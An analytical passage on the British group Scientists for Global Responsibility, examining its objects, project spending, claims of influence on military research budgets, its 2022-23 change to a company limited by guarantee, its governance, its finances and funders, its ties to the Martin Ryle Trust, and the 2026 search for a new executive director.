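Parkinson's other report that autumn reviewed 11 recent studies of how higher military spending would affect emissions. He concluded that if NATO members raised spending to their new target of 3.5% of GDP, they would probably add about 132 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, more than Chile emits within its borders.

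### What the constitution says and where the money goes

SGR's current constitution combines these interests. Its objects, listed in the organisation's *SGR is now a Company Limited by Guarantee*, include eliminating nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, moving people and money from military to civilian uses, and keeping technology within planetary boundaries, the environmental limits set by the climate and living systems.

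One of SGR's objects is to campaign for adequate analysis of the benefits and risks of technologies "with great potential for good or ill", including artificial intelligence and biotechnology, before anyone commits to using or rejecting them. This object is more cautious than the one on nuclear weapons and does not mention autonomous weapons. SGR's support for a ban on autonomous weapons fits more easily under its general aims of peace and justice.

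SGR's spending on projects shows a different set of priorities. These are the direct costs in its annual reports for two recent years:

| Project | 2021-22 | 2025-26 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responsible Science campaign (climate oath and professional bodies) | £20,933 | – |
| Globally Responsible Careers | £6,850 | – |
| School workshops and science week | £5,340 | – |
| Climate change and the military | £496 | £7,750 |
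| Military and education | – | £9,601 |
| Sports and climate | – | £5,330 |
| Closing Loops (food waste) | – | £6,000 |
| AI or autonomous weapons | – | – |
| Nuclear weapons | – | – |

In 2025-26 about 60% of this money went on the two military projects and the rest on sport and food. The table has no separate line for AI or autonomous weapons, although the same annual report opens with the harm AI is doing, including in war. It has no line for nuclear weapons either, although Webber was updating SGR's guide to them and campaigning against them. The table leaves out work by volunteers and by staff on core wages. SGR does take an interest in AI. Philip Inglesant, who advises its board, wrote articles on the subject, and the 2025 conference discussed the power of technology companies.

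SGR's largest project of 2025-26 returned to an old theme, the military's role in science education. Laura Shewan, a campaigner, worked on it from September 2025. She wrote about arms companies' links with schools and universities, joined protests at the DSEI arms fair in London and promoted SGR's careers resources to students. SGR also planned video interviews with scientists who had avoided military work, a modern equivalent of SANA's 1991 booklet.

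### The case for military research

SGR says that professional institutions either ignore its criticisms or accuse it of politicising their profession. The accusation resembles Huxley's warning to the Royal Society in 1982. SGR answers that science is never separate from the society that pays for it. If the military and large companies help decide what scientists study, leaving things as they are is also a political choice.

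That is a good answer to anyone who thinks science is currently neutral, but it does not give scientists special authority on defence policy. Langley could use official statistics to establish the ministry's share of research spending. Whether Britain should adopt non-offensive defence is a question for voters as much as for physicists. SGR's reports often move from figures to policy recommendations, and a reader can accept the figures without accepting the recommendations.

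The Ministry of Defence's *Innovation Strategy* (2007) made the government's case for military research, arguing that Britain's ability to win battles depended heavily on world-class technology and that research and innovation had also supported the country's productivity. In the *MOD Science and Technology Spending Level Report* (2013), the ministry's independent advisers on the Defence Science Advisory Council also set out why it should fund its own research.

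SGR had answered both arguments in 2005. On the economy, it accepted that radar and flat screens had come out of military work, but found that turning military research into civilian products was usually complex and expensive, with disappointing returns. If the aim is civilian technology, funding it directly does seem simpler.

SGR argued that expensive weapons did little about terrorism, poverty or climate change, and that the ministry spent only about 6% of its budget on preventing conflict. It also argued that terrorist groups now posed more of a challenge than nation states. That claim looks much weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, starting what SGR itself called the largest war in Europe since 1945. The invasion makes defence against other states harder to dismiss as a Cold War habit, though it does not justify every military project.

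Webber had gone further in a BBC World Service debate in September 2003, arguing that arms work makes war more likely. The only account of the debate is his own, in SGR's newsletter, where he wrote that his opponent, a scientist who favoured military projects, "had no answers".

### Claims of influence

In 2012 SGR claimed to have contributed to several trends it welcomed, including a halving of military research and development spending over the previous decade. The decline had started well before SGR began to study the subject. Soon after the ministry split up its research agency in 2001, the National Audit Office reported in *The management of defence research and technology* that funding had fallen by 30% since the mid-1990s. That figure covers only research and technology, which is narrower than SGR's measure, so the two cannot be treated as a single series. SGR also noted in 2005 that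 the ministry's research budget had barely changed in five years, so the later fall was not simply a steady continuation of the earlier one.

Even so, SGR's contribution to the fall was probably negligible, and there are likelier causes. Burbiel's *Trends in the military research and development strategy of the UK* (2011) explains how a long history of severe budget overruns in British weapons programmes led governments to reform how they bought equipment. Development spending can also drop when a large weapon goes into production. SGR's most direct attempt to influence the budget was a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron, in autumn 2010. In it, 36 professors asked that any cuts to science fall on military research. The letter received good press coverage, but by then most of the decade was over. In 2021 SGR protested against what it described as the largest rise in British military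 spending for 70 years.

SGR's influence on professional bodies is easier to believe. In 2019 it published research on their financial links with the fossil fuel and arms industries. When it reviewed nine of them again in 2021-22, it judged that three had made their policies much stronger: the Geological Society, the Royal Meteorological Society and the Institute of Materials, Minerals and Mining. These are small institutions compared with a government ministry, and SGR had asked them for specific changes. But SGR made the assessment itself, and it is unclear how much of the improvement its pressure caused.

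SGR has probably had the most effect on public discussion of military emissions. In 2021-22 the press covered this work about once a week, by SGR's count, and campaigners used it at the Glasgow climate talks. But in July 2026 SGR published a study of the climate strategies of 26 countries' armed forces and found little progress in cutting emissions, according to SGR's *News*.

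## Becoming a company: members, money, staff and a change of director

Until 2023 SGR was an unincorporated association, the legal form of many British clubs and campaign groups. Such a body has no legal existence apart from the people in it, so whoever signs its lease or employs its staff may have to pay its debts personally. This mattered more as SGR grew. In 2021-22 it listed seven staff, rented an office and spent about £81,000, and a committee of volunteers was responsible for all of it.

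In October 2021 the committee asked members to support exploring a change to a company limited by guarantee, and SGR recorded that they agreed. A year later members voted "overwhelmingly" to go ahead, according to SGR's *Annual Report 2022-23*. That report dates the vote to November, but an SGR summary of the new structure dates it to 19 October 2022. The October date must be right, because the Companies House entry, *SCIENTISTS FOR GLOBAL RESPONSIBILITY*, shows that the company was incorporated that day. The company took over from the association on 1 March 2023.

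SGR said it became a company to protect staff and volunteers from liability and to open up more sources of funding. If the company fails, each member owes at most £1 towards its debts. The effect on funding is harder to check. SGR has since won grants from several new funders, but it has not said whether any of them would have turned down an association. Even as an association, it raised £61,771 in grants in 2020-21, which the company has yet to match.

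### Who belongs and who decides

Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Articles of Association*, the company's constitution, limit membership to current or former scientists (including social scientists), engineers, technologists, architects and science teachers, and to people "otherwise qualified to contribute". Members must also support SGR's objects and pay an annual fee, and the directors decide whom to admit. Students, organisations and anyone else can join as supporters, but supporters cannot vote. SGR publishes only the combined number of members and supporters, so outsiders cannot tell how many people can vote.

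Each member has one vote at a general meeting, and the quorum is 25 members or 5% of the membership, whichever is smaller. Members can elect up to five advisors to the board, and the directors may consult them on strategy. Members see the accounts, but the directors formally approve them. Members' strongest powers come from company law, which lets them demand a general meeting, remove a director, or amend the articles by a three-quarters majority.

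Members no longer elect the people who run SGR. They had elected the old committee, and at the 2022 meeting they also elected the company's first six directors. These were Webber, Maskell, Simon Reed, the energy researcher Keith Baker, and two staff members, Parkinson and the finance and membership manager, Emily Heath. Since then the board has appointed new directors itself. They serve three-year terms, and the board can reappoint them any number of times. Members still elect advisors, who may attend and speak at board meetings but cannot vote.

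The board has used this power cautiously so far. When Reed left in January 2025, it appointed Nico Edwards, a researcher on militarism and climate change. Members had already elected Edwards to the old committee in 2021 and as an advisor three months before the appointment.

The articles allow up to three members of staff to sit on the board ex officio, provided that the other directors outnumber them. The board currently has two staff directors, Parkinson and Heath, and four appointed directors. One of the four, Maskell, also co-ordinates SGR's education projects "on a consultancy basis", according to SGR's staff page. The board meets the rule, but half of its members work for SGR. The articles permit directors to provide paid services and normally require anyone with a conflict of interest to withdraw from the discussion and the vote.

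#### The question at the 2024 meeting

At the annual meeting in October 2024, Steve Ballard, who had served on the old committee until 2021, asked how the directors were accountable and how they were elected or appointed. Heath replied that members had agreed the articles in 2022 and had elected all six directors then in office, but that the board would appoint future ones, according to the draft minutes in Scientists for Global Responsibility's *SGR's Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025). Webber added that directors resign in rotation so that the others can choose whether to reappoint them. The minutes also record that members can put themselves forward as advisors or directors, and that SGR has its accounts independently examined.

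The answer was accurate, but it mostly explained where the rules came from. Rotation makes directors answerable to one another, not to the members. The real safeguard is the members' power to remove a director. Heath and Webber could have mentioned this, but the minutes do not record either of them doing so.

In practice members may not have lost much. Only three people volunteered in 2025 for up to five advisor places. Thirty-one members attended the 2024 meeting, and eight of them were directors, staff or advisors. Contested elections would be hard to hold with so few people. Still, members used to be able to replace an unpopular committee simply by voting for someone else, and now they would have to organise opposition to the directors.

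### Eight years of accounts

SGR's annual reports give these figures for financial years ending in February:

| Year | Income | Grants | Subscriptions | Spending | Year-end balance | Members and supporters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018-19 | £47,555 | £15,024 | £19,607 | £51,324 | £28,768 | – |
| 2019-20 | £53,422 | £22,452 | £19,681 | £59,538 | £22,652 | nearly 690 |
| 2020-21 | £86,077 | £61,771 | £18,700 | £56,037 | £52,693 | nearly 690 |
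| 2021-22 | £87,565 | £48,805 | £18,661 | £80,932 | £59,327 | 664 |
| 2022-23 | £46,700 | £22,381 | £16,502 | £75,085 | £30,942 | 658 |
| 2023-24 | £61,927 | £32,231 | £17,405 | £65,996 | £26,873 | 603 |
| 2024-25 | £83,756 | £41,660 | £16,766 | £65,692 | £44,938 | 589 |
| 2025-26 | £80,828 | £55,999 | £15,387 | £78,261 | £47,504 | 562 |

The spending total for 2024-25 is from Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Annual Report 2024-25*. The following year's report repeats the 2023-24 total by mistake. The first two membership figures are for "members" alone, but SGR probably counted the same people as in the later totals, since those are close to the earlier figures.

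In 2025-26, grants made up 69% of SGR's income and subscriptions 19%. The annual appeal raised £5,173, although some of that year's donations arrived too late to be counted. The rest of the income came from other donations and small items. The grants SGR itemises add up to £52,699, which leaves £3,300 of its grant income unexplained.

Core wages came to £36,693, or 47% of spending. Printing, postage, insurance and other running costs were just under £10,000, and the remaining £31,777 went on projects and a part-time communications assistant. SGR ended the year with a small surplus. About £25,000 of its balance was unrestricted, enough for roughly six months of core costs.

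The number of members and supporters has fallen by almost a fifth since February 2020, and by a third since the merger with AESR. In 2021-22 SGR sent out several thousand joining leaflets with *Ethical Consumer* and two other magazines, but its numbers still fell slightly over the next year. Subscription income has dropped by about a fifth since 2018-19, before allowing for inflation.

SGR has come to rely more on grants to cover its core costs. The comparison figures in Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Annual Report 2019-20* (2020) show that it received more from subscriptions than from grants in 2018-19. Subscriptions, the appeal and donations together covered about 70% of core costs that year, and about half by 2025-26. SGR therefore only partly depends on subscriptions and donations for its basic running costs, although its funding policy still states that it depends on them. Most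 of the remainder has to come from grants, including the share of each project grant that pays for overheads.

Grants are also less dependable. In 2022-23, the year members voted for the company, grant income fell by more than half and SGR spent £28,385 more than it received. Three posts ended because their funding had run out. According to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Annual Report 2023-24*, reserves fell the next year to about four months of core costs. They recovered in 2024-25, helped by an appeal that raised £17,800. This was three times the previous year's total because the Martin Ryle Trust had agreed to double donations.

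### Whose money SGR accepts

SGR criticises professional bodies for taking money from arms and fossil fuel companies, so it needs strict funding rules of its own. *Our policy on sources of funding* (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2024) rules out money from both industries, from armed forces and defence ministries, and from companies whose main business is unsustainable or involves technologies with large, unpredictable risks, such as nuclear power. SGR keeps its reserves in bank deposits, mainly with the Co-operative Bank and Triodos, and does not invest in financial markets.

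The main funders in 2025-26 were Network for Social Change, which gave £20,000 for the project on the military and education, and the Marmot Charitable Trust, which gave £15,000 for work on military emissions. The National Lottery's climate fund provided £7,500 for the food project. SGR names its funders each year and usually states the amounts, so readers can judge whether a grant might have influenced a report.

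The policy excludes companies with a commercial interest in SGR's findings, but not funders who would welcome its conclusions. For example, the Left group in the European Parliament paid for the 2021 report on the emissions of EU militaries. The group had political reasons to want the report, though that does not make it wrong, and SGR disclosed the funding. In 2024-25 the New Weather Institute gave £15,000 for research on sport and the climate. Simms, SGR's assistant director, co-founded the institute and worked on the resulting reports.

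### The Martin Ryle Trust and charitable status

SGR does not appear to be a registered charity. It gives a company number but no charity number, and it would need the Martin Ryle Trust less if it were a charity. A few clauses in its articles mention "trustees" and "charity trustees", probably because the drafter adapted a charity's template.

This status gives SGR more freedom to campaign. A charity cannot legally exist for a political purpose, and several of SGR's objects, such as eliminating nuclear weapons, are political or close to it. But unlike a charity, SGR cannot reclaim tax on donations, and foundations that give only to charities cannot fund it directly. SGR reports to Companies House, and the Charity Commission does not supervise it.

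The Martin Ryle Trust avoids much of this. Its founding deed dates from 5 September 1988, and the Charity Commission's *Governing document THE MARTIN RYLE TRUST* gives its purpose as research and public education on reducing violence between states, particularly nuclear violence. The trust interprets this broadly enough to include scientists' careers and the global environment. It can recover tax on donations, and it passes money from SGR's appeals on to SGR.

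The trust's grants to SGR rose from £30,966 in the year to June 2024 to £55,851 in the year to June 2025, according to the Martin Ryle Trust's *Trustees' Annual Report* (2024) and *Trustees' Annual Report* (2025). The second figure is surprisingly large because SGR's own reports list less than £37,000 from the trust over two financial years, even if both appeals count in full. Most likely, some of the grants SGR lists under other funders' names reached it through the trust. This would fit the rise in the trust's own income from grants and donations, from £11,774 to £52,172 over the same period. It would not be improper, but it would make the trust more important to SGR than SGR's lists of funders suggest.

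The trust also holds money for SGR that is not in SGR's accounts. In June 2025, after receiving a legacy of £34,634, it had £31,727 in a fund reserved for SGR, up from £836 a year earlier. This made SGR's finances somewhat more secure than its own balance suggested.

The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE MARTIN RYLE TRUST* names four trustees, all with links to SGR. Webber chairs both organisations. Nelson, the trust's treasurer, was once SGR's treasurer. Spedding co-edited SGR's careers guides, and Tim Foxon attended its 2024 annual meeting as a member. The trust is open about existing mainly to support SGR, and there is no sign that anyone has misused its money. But its grants don't show that outsiders consider SGR's work worth funding. Grants from Marmot or Network for Social Change are better evidence of that.

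### Part-time staff and the end of the office

SGR has never employed many people. It took on Simms as a part-time assistant director shortly before 2019-20, and in January 2021 Heath succeeded Vanessa Moss, who had been office manager for six years. Other posts have started and ended with their funding. Liz Kalaugher, for instance, ran the Responsible Science campaign from October 2020 until the end of 2022, and Shewan had a nine-month contract on the military and education project.

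After leaving Kent, SGR had an office at Halton Mill, outside Lancaster. In September 2020 it moved to a greener office in the city centre, in a well-insulated building that staff could reach on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, according to SGR's *Annual Report 2020-21* (2021). The new office was more expensive. Rent, insurance and utilities reached £6,079 in 2023-24, and SGR sublet some spare space to help pay for it.

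SGR gave up the office in August 2024, and everyone has worked from home since. The four staff who lived in Lancaster began meeting over lunch in a vegan café. In 2025-26 the same costs were £937, about £5,000 below their peak. That saving equals a third of a year's subscriptions.

### The search for a new director

In autumn 2026 SGR advertised for a successor to Parkinson. Its advertisement, *SGR seeks a new Executive Director*, offered a permanent post of 15 hours a week, with six months' probation. The salary was £42,123 pro rata, or about £16,850, plus an allowance for working at home. Applications closed on 9 November, and interviews were due in the week of 23 November.

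The advertisement gives no reason for the vacancy, and neither Parkinson nor SGR seems to have explained it publicly. On 29 November SGR's staff page still listed him as executive director, and SGR does not appear to have announced an appointment. The new executive director will normally join the board automatically, without a vote by members. The other directors could keep Parkinson on the board by appointing him to a different seat.

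The new director will have to propose and run SGR's projects, represent it in the media and raise more money from foundations, members and supporters. The fundraising is urgent because the Marmot project was due to finish in June 2026, the military and education project was due to finish at about the same time, and the food project runs only until early 2027. These three projects accounted for £42,500 of the £55,999 SGR received in grants in 2025-26.

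SGR says the post's hours could increase if fundraising succeeds. Making it full time would add about £25,000 a year in salary alone, more than subscriptions and the appeal together brought in during 2025-26.
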